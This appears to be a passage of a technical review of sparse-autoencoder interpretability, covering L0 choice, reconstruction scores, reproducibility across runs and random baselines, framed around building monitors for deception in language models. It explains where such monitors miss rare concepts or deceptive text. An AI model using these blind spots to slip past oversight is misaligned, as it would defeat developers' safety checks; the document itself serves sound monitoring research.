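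Raising L0 seems to reduce a feature's sensitivity, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define as how often a feature that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of k, using 10 million activations and three random seeds for each. The table gives averages over the widths for "rare" features, those that fire on 0.5–5% of activations.

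| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Examples near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Sensitivity fell by 14.8 points as k rose from 32 to 128, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points. Reconstruction improved as k rose, with mean squared error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

This happens because of how TopK selects features. Suppose the cutoff on some text is 1.00, and a paraphrase lowers every relevant score by 0.05. A feature that scored 3.00 stays active, but one that scored 1.02 is replaced by another feature, even though the model represents the meaning almost as strongly as before. A larger k admits more features that score close to the cutoff. When Huang and colleagues sorted active features into eight groups by distance from the cutoff, paraphrasing switched off 94% of those in the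 nearest group and 0.6% of those in the farthest. In a public JumpReLU SAE, where features were grouped by distance from their learned thresholds, it switched off 62% of the nearest group and 1.5% of the farthest.

The last column of the table, the share of examples near the cutoff, is weaker evidence. An example counts as near the cutoff if its k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores differ by less than 0.01. Scores usually lie closer together further down the ranking, so this share would tend to rise with k even if the features stayed just as reliable.

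Huang and colleagues propose fixing this by adding a term to the training loss. For each feature active on a text, the term penalizes the SAE unless, on the paraphrase, that feature outscores the features ranked just below the cutoff by a small margin. At a width of 12,288 and k = 128, this raised rare-feature sensitivity from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts not used for tuning, with almost no change in reconstruction. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff instead quadrupled reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity.

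But much of the improvement may come from features firing more readily on all text. In a related test, the repair raised the share of rare features that stayed active on the true paraphrase by 6.5 points, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text by 5.5 points. The repair made little difference in larger models, with a gain of 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

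The main experiment also has limits. The researchers trained the SAEs on single tokens but tested them on the average activation of a whole text, a kind of input that was not in the training data. Absolute figures also vary a lot with the evaluation. For the same width and k, baseline sensitivity is 58.5% in the main comparison, 45.4% in an appendix and 46.7% on the held-out texts. Even the rarest features tested fire on 0.5% of activations, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that occur once in ten million activations.

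### Whether the two findings conflict

*Sparse but Wrong* supports an L0 of about 200 over lower values, while Huang and colleagues found damage between 32 and 128. But the first tests whether a feature's direction matches one concept, and the second tests whether the feature keeps firing after the wording changes. A higher L0 could give cleaner directions and also let in more borderline activations.

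Sensitivity is also measured only on texts where the feature already fired. Suppose 100 texts all contain a concept (the figures are invented). With k = 32, the concept's feature fires on 50 of them and stays active on the paraphrases of 40, a sensitivity of 80%. With k = 128, it fires on 90 and stays active on the paraphrases of 54, a sensitivity of 60%. The second feature seems less reliable by this measure, but it fires on more of the texts that contain the concept. On the synthetic benchmark, a higher L0 similarly increased recall (the share of a concept's appearances that the feature detects) but reduced precision (the share of the feature's activations that are correct).

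The fall in sensitivity may not be general either. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested Gemma Scope dictionaries and found that average sensitivity rose slightly with L0 at a fixed width. Width had a larger effect, with average sensitivity falling from 92–94% at 65,000 features to 85–87% at 1 million. Both trends held when they controlled for how often features fire. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so its features don't compete to be among a fixed number of active ones. That may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different language models, widths and test texts.

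A budget that is too small can also make features unstable. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the budget is no larger than the number of directions in which activations vary locally, an SAE with low error must assign different sets of features to some nearly identical activations. So the results don't support a rule that fewer active features are safer. The missing experiment is a single sweep of L0, from about 30 to well above 200, that measures both kinds of failure on the same SAEs.

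### What to sweep and report

L0 can't be chosen from the reconstruction curve. When L0 is low, optimising reconstruction favours features that mix concepts. When L0 is high, error can keep falling while rare features become less stable. Comparing the reconstruction of different SAE designs at one fixed L0 has the same weakness. In the synthetic benchmark, SAEs that pick features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but matched the true concepts poorly.

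Sparse probing is a better guide, but Chanin points out that it doesn't penalize a feature for firing too often, because the probe learns its own threshold for each feature. In his synthetic tests, decoder directions still matched the true concepts well at high L0, while firing accuracy reached a clear peak and then declined as L0 rose in most designs. The best L0 for an alarm, which depends on when a feature fires, may therefore be lower than the best L0 for steering, which depends on its direction.

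A developer choosing a dictionary for an alarm could train SAEs at the intended width with L0 values that double from about 25 to 800, with at least three seeds each, and report for every value:

- s_n or the average cosine between decoder directions, to rule out values that are clearly too low.
- Sparse probing accuracy on many datasets. For a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin calculated that two single-feature scores must differ by 0.035 to exceed the noise of the standard test with 5 datasets, but by only 0.004 in a version with 113. Differences between training seeds come on top of that.
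- The precision and recall of the particular feature on labelled examples, at the threshold the alarm will use.
- How often the feature survives paraphrasing, together with how often it fires on unrelated text.

The alarm's threshold can be higher than the SAE's cutoff. A developer could train with an L0 high enough to avoid mixing features, then ignore activations just above the cutoff, where paraphrasing does the most damage. The higher threshold will miss weak cases, and the recall figure should include those misses.

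## What reconstruction loss measures and what it misses

Researchers who want to show that a dictionary covers most of what a layer represents usually report its explained variance and loss recovered. Both scores are averages over many tokens, so they mostly reflect common concepts. A dictionary can score well on both and still lack a feature for a rare and dangerous concept. The scores also depend on the layer and the test text, which makes a single passing score hard to defend.

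### Why the two scores disagree

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, while loss recovered depends only on directions whose loss changes the model's next-token predictions. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along a direction that later layers ignore and a variance of 1 along a direction that decides the next token. An SAE that reconstructs only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but ruins the prediction, while one that reconstructs only the second leaves the prediction intact despite explaining 1% of the variance.

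Among similar SAEs, squared error and added next-token loss usually rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed L0 and varied only the width, the added loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. But their TopK SAEs added less loss than the other designs they tried at the same squared error. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, that SAEs left a similar share of variance unexplained at all three sites they trained on, but consistently increased the loss more at the residual stream. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything from earlier layers, while the other two sites carry only one layer's contribution.

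Training time can also change the ranking. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis* (mongoobi, 2026), a small blog experiment, compared SAEs for two Pythia models after 10 million tokens. The SAE for the larger model had better explained variance but worse next-token loss than the other, a mismatch that went away with longer training.

The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts a finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors increase a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to lie along directions in which real activations vary, where a change raises the loss more.

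An imperfect reconstruction can improve a model's predictions. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for vision models, describes SAEs whose reconstructions lowered the model's loss at some layers, so loss recovered exceeded 100%. The SAEs may have removed noise. This gives an auditor little reassurance, because the original model still contains whatever the SAEs removed.

### What a score of 98% leaves out

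OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which has 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures can be true of one dictionary because the zeroing baseline is easy to beat. In the earlier invented example, with a loss of 2.0 normally and 12.0 under zeroing, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. The extra 0.18 is small next to the 10 points that zeroing adds, but a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.04 (also invented), a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.19.

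A stricter baseline would give a much lower score. Measured against a separate, weaker language model with a loss of 2.5 instead of against zeroing, the SAE with a loss of 2.18 would score 64%.

The 10% figure dates from 2024 and describes one dictionary, so it is a poor guide to current SAEs. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used it to illustrate how much inserting an SAE degrades a model. To compute a new compute equivalent, researchers need the losses of similar models trained with less compute, which few people outside the developer have. A compute equivalent also doesn't show which abilities survive. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may keep some skills that a smaller model lacks and lose others that the smaller model has. *Aligned Training* (2026) still measures recovered loss against zeroed activations, while McDougall and colleagues avoid the baseline problem by reporting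 the increase in loss itself.

### A missing concept barely changes the average

Michaud and colleagues write an SAE's expected loss as a sum over concepts:

expected loss = Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

Here p_i is the share of tokens on which concept i appears, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that concept when the SAE uses n_i features for it. The formula assumes that concepts don't overlap, which is only roughly true, but it shows that rare concepts contribute so little to the total loss because each concept's loss is multiplied by its frequency.

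Take a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 and carries 5% of the variance there. If the dictionary misses it altogether, the unexplained share of variance rises by

0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

An explained variance of 0.8 would fall to 0.7999995. The dictionary could lack 20,000 such concepts before the score dropped by 0.01.

Loss recovered is no better than reconstruction loss at detecting that a rare concept is missing. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000 but is so important that omitting it adds 5 to the next-token loss there. The average loss then rises by 0.00005. If zeroing the activations would raise the average loss by 10, loss recovered falls by 0.0005 percentage points.

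Changes of this size are too small to detect in practice. McDougall and colleagues compute their scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, in which the concept would appear about 21 times. Engels and colleagues use 247,000 activations, in which it would appear two or three times. Some averages also leave out the tokens that are reconstructed worst. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) drops the 5% of tokens with the highest relative error and the 5% with the lowest, because a few extreme tokens would otherwise dominate the result. This is sensible for comparing layers, but if a missing concept causes unusually large errors, its tokens are among those dropped.

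By the same arithmetic, if the total unexplained share of variance is U, a completely missing concept's frequency times its share of the variance where it appears is at most U. An explained variance of 0.98 therefore rules out the complete loss of a concept that appears on 10% of tokens and accounts for half the variance there, since losing it would lower explained variance by 0.05. To rule out the loss of the rare concept above, explained variance would have to exceed 0.9999995. A global threshold can catch a badly trained SAE or the loss of something common and strong, but it can't guarantee anything about a rare dangerous concept. On synthetic data, even common directions can be missing from a dictionary that explains most of the variance.

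When explained variance is calculated only on tokens that contain the concept, the concept's absence from the autoencoder lowers it by 0.05, for instance from 0.80 to 0.75. To detect this drop, an auditor would need enough labelled examples of the concept. They would also need a comparison set of similar text without it, because tokens that contain the concept may be harder to reconstruct for other reasons.

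Better reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has learned new concepts. *Domain Specific SAEs* compares three ways of adapting an SAE for Gemma 2B to school and college textbooks: fine-tuning a general SAE, training a small new one, and training a small one on the general SAE's reconstruction error. The first two recovered slightly more of the loss than the third. But the fine-tuned features were almost the same as the old ones, with the same top examples and so the same labels. The SAE trained on the reconstruction error found rarer features that were less like the existing ones. In a blind comparison on college mathematics, raters also judged its features more specific to the subject than those of the small SAE trained directly on the textbooks. A developer who chose by loss recovered would therefore have rejected the method that found the most new features, though the experiment covers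 only one model and a few subjects.

### What the leftover error contains

The variance that an SAE fails to explain is sometimes called dark matter. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error x − x̂ from the activation x with a linear map, using public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

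If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the resulting error should be linearly predictable from x. Suppose the concept has direction d and its strength can be recovered from x with a linear probe. The missing piece is then that strength times d, which is a linear function of x. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, since the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. But shrinkage alone would produce an error along x, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with x.

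The journal version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), separates three parts of the error at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with an L0 of about 60. It fits the unexplained share at width W as

0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction brings the unexplained share down to about 0.122 at every width. The fitted formula gives these values:

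| Width | Unexplained share | Shrinks with width | Linear, remains | Nonlinear, remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit, if the trend holds | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error that shrinks with width to concepts the SAE has not yet learned. The nonlinear part seems to be something else. When they trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, versus 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing feature activations lowered the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. These differences are modest, and at other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width.

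Nonlinear error could come from curved shapes that a few straight directions fit badly, or from noise in the activations, as Gao and colleagues suggested for the error that remained in their own scaling laws. But when Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, next-token loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. The model therefore uses some of the information in the nonlinear part, and a wider dictionary may never include a feature for it.

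They also found that wide and narrow SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Multiplying a narrow SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted much of the variation in a wider SAE's errors. A developer could therefore use a narrow SAE, which takes less compute to train, to check whether the text of interest is unusually hard to reconstruct before training a wide one.

Later work suggests that some of the error reflects poor coverage of particular kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. On that text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error and less of it was linearly predictable, so the Gemma Scope SAEs had left out linear structure that a dictionary could have represented. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains theoretically how a missing concept can stay in the error, even at a stable solution,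 if it varies widely while the existing features are off. Its tests on real dictionaries also point to whitespace patterns in code that the SAE left in the error but could usefully have captured.

A developer can look for a particular concept in the reconstruction error by training a linear probe on x − x̂. If that probe detects the concept but a probe trained on x̂ does not, the dictionary has left the concept out. Probing only the error gives weaker evidence, because shrinkage leaves traces there even of concepts the dictionary has learned.

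### Layers differ in how well any dictionary can do

Zaher and colleagues measured reconstruction for 844 Gemma Scope SAEs at all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Relative error rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle, dipped, and then rose sharply at the end. SAEs with a higher L0 had lower error at every layer, but the pattern was the same.

They describe each layer with a scaling law that Gao and colleagues had fitted at one layer of GPT-4:

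error = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here n is the width and k is the L0. The exponent α sets how quickly extra width helps, and B is a floor that extra width doesn't lower. Most layers have SAEs at only two widths, too few to estimate the floor, so the researchers left B out when comparing layers. At three layers of Gemma-2-2B, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Quadrupling the width cuts the error by 15% at an exponent of 0.12 and by 27% at 0.23. GPT-4's published exponent, 0.181, comes from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. In the Gemma models, width helps more at that depth than in the middle, so a developer who applied OpenAI's trend to a middle layer would probably expect too much from a wider SAE.

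Zaher and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. The activations at a layer lie near a surface with an intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which they vary near any point) and a curvature (how quickly the surface bends away from flat). A surface with more dimensions needs more features to cover it. Curvature causes a different problem because a few active features span a flat space, and a curved surface departs from any flat approximation by an amount that grows with the curvature and the square of the distance. For a surface of dimension d, capturing both the flat directions and the bends can take up to d + d(d+1)/2 active features. At the layers where they could estimate a floor, d was about 15–26, which gives 135–377 features, well above the L0 of 50 they used for most comparisons.

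In real layers, dimension and curvature are correlated, so the researchers built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast reconstruction error fell as SAE width increased, and curvature explained 9%. For the error remaining at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

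The evidence from language models is less direct. The two measures together predicted the exponents of held-out groups of layers better than depth alone did, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. But the researchers could estimate a floor at only six layers, and the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries had less training relative to their size, which can make extra width look less useful than it is. The wall also can't be absolute because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, though it would be useless for interpretation.

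Using one cut-off for all layers is unsound. According to the fit for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, explained variance at an L0 of 60 levels off at about 0.81 as the dictionary gets wider. Every dictionary at that layer and L0 would therefore fail a cut-off of 0.85, while a mediocre dictionary could pass at a layer that is easier to reconstruct. It is fairer to compare SAEs at the same layer, with the same L0 and test text.

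### Reconstruction on the text the claim concerns

Published scores mostly come from ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues evaluate the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on text like their training data unless they note otherwise. Safety claims usually concern other material, such as long conversations in which a model pursues a task and may hide what it is doing. McDougall and colleagues also list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

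Reconstruction doesn't always get worse on new text. Zaher and colleagues found that errors on web pages and Wikipedia articles closely tracked each other across layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) likewise reports high loss recovered on Wikipedia text and on held-out samples of the SAEs' own training mix. But Wikipedia is an easy test for an SAE trained largely on general prose. And only 1% of the training mix was text about emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly. About two of the 200 held-out samples would be of that kind, so the average gives almost no information about loss recovered on such text.

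Reconstruction can fail badly when the task changes. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs for a model that handles both images and text. On held-out image captions, loss recovered was about as good as for language-only models. On multiple-choice questions about images, inserting the reconstructions at only the image tokens reduced accuracy slightly, but inserting them at all tokens reduced it to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The researchers think the likely cause is that the SAE's training data was mainly captions with simple instructions. The good caption score with reconstructions at all tokens supports that explanation and shows that loss recovered on familiar text did not predict the failure.

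Scores can also vary between tokens in the same dataset. In *Beyond Semantics* (2026), an SAE for the vision model DINOv2-L left 11.5% of the variance unexplained over all tokens but only 0.1% on tokens whose activations had unusually large norms. A single score over all tokens would hide a similar difference between a model's ordinary replies and its deceptive ones.

A developer who wants to monitor for deception should measure reconstruction loss on transcripts of deception, at the tokens where the monitor will run, and compare it with the loss on similar honest transcripts. The developer can also replace the model's activations with their reconstructions and check whether the model still deceives. If the deception stops while the model otherwise works normally, the autoencoder has probably lost information the deception depends on. If the deception continues, the reconstruction has kept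 enough information to produce it, though that information may be spread over many features that nobody has labelled as deception.

How much reconstruction matters also depends on how the SAE is used. *What Remains After Concept Erasure* (2026) uses SAEs to test whether image generators still hold concepts that their developers tried to erase. In one check, lowering an SAE's explained variance from 0.78 to 0.47 did not change how well the method recovered the concept, because the method changes only the chosen features and leaves the reconstruction error in the model's activations. Reconstruction matters more for an audit that treats inactive features as evidence that a concept is absent, because the audit cannot detect anything in the error.

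## Telling learned features from chance

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well and have features that people can name, even if it has learned little of what the language model represents. Researchers check for this by training the same SAE several times, training SAEs on artificial data whose true concepts they know, or comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones. All three checks give reasons to distrust the usual scores, but the best-known result, that partly random SAEs do about as well as trained ones, is weaker evidence than it sounds.

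### Repeat runs find partly different features

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this difference by training two SAEs with 32,768 features on activations from Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,072 features trained on activations from Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

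Training more SAEs recovers more of the missing features, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to letters inside longer words, often non-English ones.

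With 96 runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, could estimate how often each individual feature comes back. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 features and k = 64, and calculated for each feature in one SAE

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a feature at cosine ≥ 0.7) / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average rate was about 75%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, but the models and widths also differed.

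Stability depends on the design of the SAE and on how many features are active:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The JumpReLU SAE matched the TopK SAE with k = 80 on reconstruction and had a third as many unstable features. In the main TopK setting, longer training lowered the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

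Unstable features mattered less on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned word fragments more often. The researchers removed random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features four times as large to make up for their weaker activity. Removing the unstable features still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. But we can learn little about rare concepts from these averages.

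Peng and colleagues trained one extra SAE at each of three widths on Gemini text embeddings. They counted how many decoder directions had a one-to-one match, again at a cosine of at least 0.7:

| Width | k | Features with a match in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in wider dictionaries and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. But in Peng and colleagues' results, the number of matched features rises fivefold between the two larger widths, so extra width adds reproducible features as well as unreproducible ones. Some of the drop in the percentage of matched features may come from the larger k at the greatest width, since both other studies found that a larger k reduces agreement. Peng and colleagues' earlier result that common features persist better across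 widths suggests that features for rare concepts, which safety work often depends on, are also the least reproducible between runs.

### What an unstable feature can still support

A feature's measured error rates remain valid even if other training runs don't reproduce the feature. For example, a "deception" feature may still catch 90% of labelled deceptive transcripts. But instability weakens inferences from the feature to the language model. If only one run in ten produces a feature for concealed intentions, the boundaries of that concept may come from the SAE rather than the model.

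Instability also weakens the claim that a dictionary lists everything important. If a concept gets its own feature in half of all runs, a single dictionary has a 50% chance of missing it, and five independent dictionaries have a 3% chance of all missing it. If it gets a feature in only 5% of runs, an auditor would need about 45 dictionaries for a 90% chance of finding it.

Unstable features can still span a reproducible subspace. Suppose a model represents several related concepts in a plane. One SAE could cover the plane with features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each SAE can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active features. But the closest features across the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match.

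Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in one plane. Features for the other 80 recurred in nearly every run, while features for the concepts in the plane reappeared at a rate of about 25%. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Unstable features differed between runs, but the region they spanned in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. That region effectively takes up 59–65% of the dimensions of the activation space, or at least 450 of GPT-2's 768, so it is too large to represent a single concept such as deception. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

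A claim about a smaller group of features could still hold. In the plane example, no label carries over from one dictionary to the other, but both dictionaries give an activation's position in the plane. A developer could identify the deception-related features in several runs, build one detector from each run's group and check whether the detectors flag the same transcripts. If they do, the activations carry information about deception regardless of how each run divides it into features. This would support a monitor built on the whole group, but not the claim that any one feature in it is the model's own concept of deception.

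Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeat runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. It might be worse for an auditor looking for rare concepts, since selecting for recurrence tends to remove features that fire rarely.

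Separate runs can agree on a feature that is wrong. In the earlier example of hedging, mixing 0.4 of "money" into the "deception" feature lowers the reconstruction error. Training pushes every run toward this mixture, so 96 runs could learn the same wrong direction. Repeat runs can rule out accidents of the starting weights, but they can't rule out errors that lower the training loss.

### Tests with known answers

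On artificial data, researchers choose the concept directions and add them together to make activations, so they can compare a dictionary's directions with the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct width and L0, though nobody knows these values for a real model.

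In one version, all 3,200 directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 directions (counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match), and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in 1 of 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

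This test is very crowded, so directions interfere with one another. If every active direction has strength 1, interference gives an absent direction a typical score of √(20/100), or about 0.45, positive or negative. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent directions would score above 1, the average score of a direction that is present. An encoder would therefore often pick the wrong features even if it knew every true direction. Still, in the equal-frequency version, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the directions, so the other designs' failure in that version must come from how they learn.

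TopK's advantage probably doesn't carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on active features, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. But when they repeated their random-baseline tests on Gemma-2-2B, TopK was no easier to tell apart from the baselines than the other designs were, and they suspect the synthetic result is an artefact of the simple set-up. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on GPT-2, TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable.

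Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the concepts belong to trees, in which a child concept can appear only if its parent does and siblings never appear together. Other concepts are weakly correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because a real dictionary probably also has fewer features than the model has concepts. By the calculation above, interference gives an absent direction a typical score of only about 0.21, and hardly any absent directions would outscore one that is present.

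Even here, no SAE design recovered the concepts cleanly. The researchers treated each feature as a detector for the concept closest to its direction. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, 12% of a typical feature's activations would be false alarms, and the feature would miss 12% of its concept's occurrences. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common concepts reached 0.974. Part of the difference may come from thresholds, since the researchers tuned one for each probe but counted an SAE feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

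Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed one property of the data at a time. When they packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, most SAE designs explained less variance. SAEs that pick features one at a time explained more variance, but their features matched the true concepts less well, so the extra reconstruction came from fitting interference between concepts. When concepts varied more in strength, feature directions became more accurate but detection got worse, because a weak activation is hard to tell from interference. A feature can therefore have the right direction for steering a model but detect its concept poorly.

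Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again recovered the concepts best. Matryoshka came last, although it was the best design in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which included BatchTopK and JumpReLU but not plain TopK. The two groups trained their SAEs differently, so the 7–9% figure may partly reflect the training method and is not a reliable estimate for these designs in general.

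In both tests, every concept is a single straight direction. This makes them easier than real activations in one respect, so there is little reason to trust a design elsewhere if it fails them. Success on SynthSAEBench is weak evidence of how a design handles rare concepts, because even the benchmark's rarest concept appears in about 1 of 2,000 activations.

### Partly random dictionaries on a real model

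For Gemma-2-2B, where the true concepts are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score when part of it can't learn. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens, along with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each decoder direction keeps its random starting value, while the encoder trains normally.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
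- Soft-frozen decoder: decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starts.

The headline comparison is that the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 on single-feature probing, against 0.72, and 0.73 on the RAVEL editing test, against 0.72. But no single baseline achieved all of these scores, as the BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160 show:

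| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. The fully frozen versions also reconstructed activations much less well than the trained SAE. With JumpReLU, they explained about 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE, so they left nearly three times as much unexplained.

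#### How much the soft-frozen version can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to a trained SAE overall, but it is far from random. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction equals 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular unit vector, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose the perpendicular vector freely. If that vector points along a concept, the feature has a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma-2-2B.

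Several such features together can represent the concept better than any one of them. Suppose ten features with unrelated starting directions each have a cosine of 0.6 with the concept and fire with strength 1. Their sum has a component of 6 along the concept and a random remainder of about 0.8 × √10 = 2.5, so its cosine with the concept is 0.92. The SAE would have learned the concept across the group, even though each feature still points mostly in a random direction.

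Korznikov and colleagues call the permitted changes vanishingly small. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any soft-frozen feature could reach a given concept direction. This calculation rules out a feature that points exactly along the concept direction, but not one that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

The researchers' results with tighter limits better support their case that editing and single-feature probing scores are weak evidence of learning. When each direction had to keep a cosine of 0.95 with its starting direction, the free component shrank from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These two scores therefore change little with how much the decoder can learn.

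#### What the matching scores measure

Freezing the decoder is a poor control for interpretability and probing. Both tests depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder still trains normally when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

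The frozen encoder still reached 0.64 on single-feature probing, where guessing gives 0.50. The test uses labels to choose the best of tens of thousands of features, and some random ones will follow a common concept by luck. The same luck raises the score when a developer searches a dictionary for the best "deception" feature. Running the same search on a frozen-encoder SAE of the same width would show how much of the accuracy comes from having many candidates.

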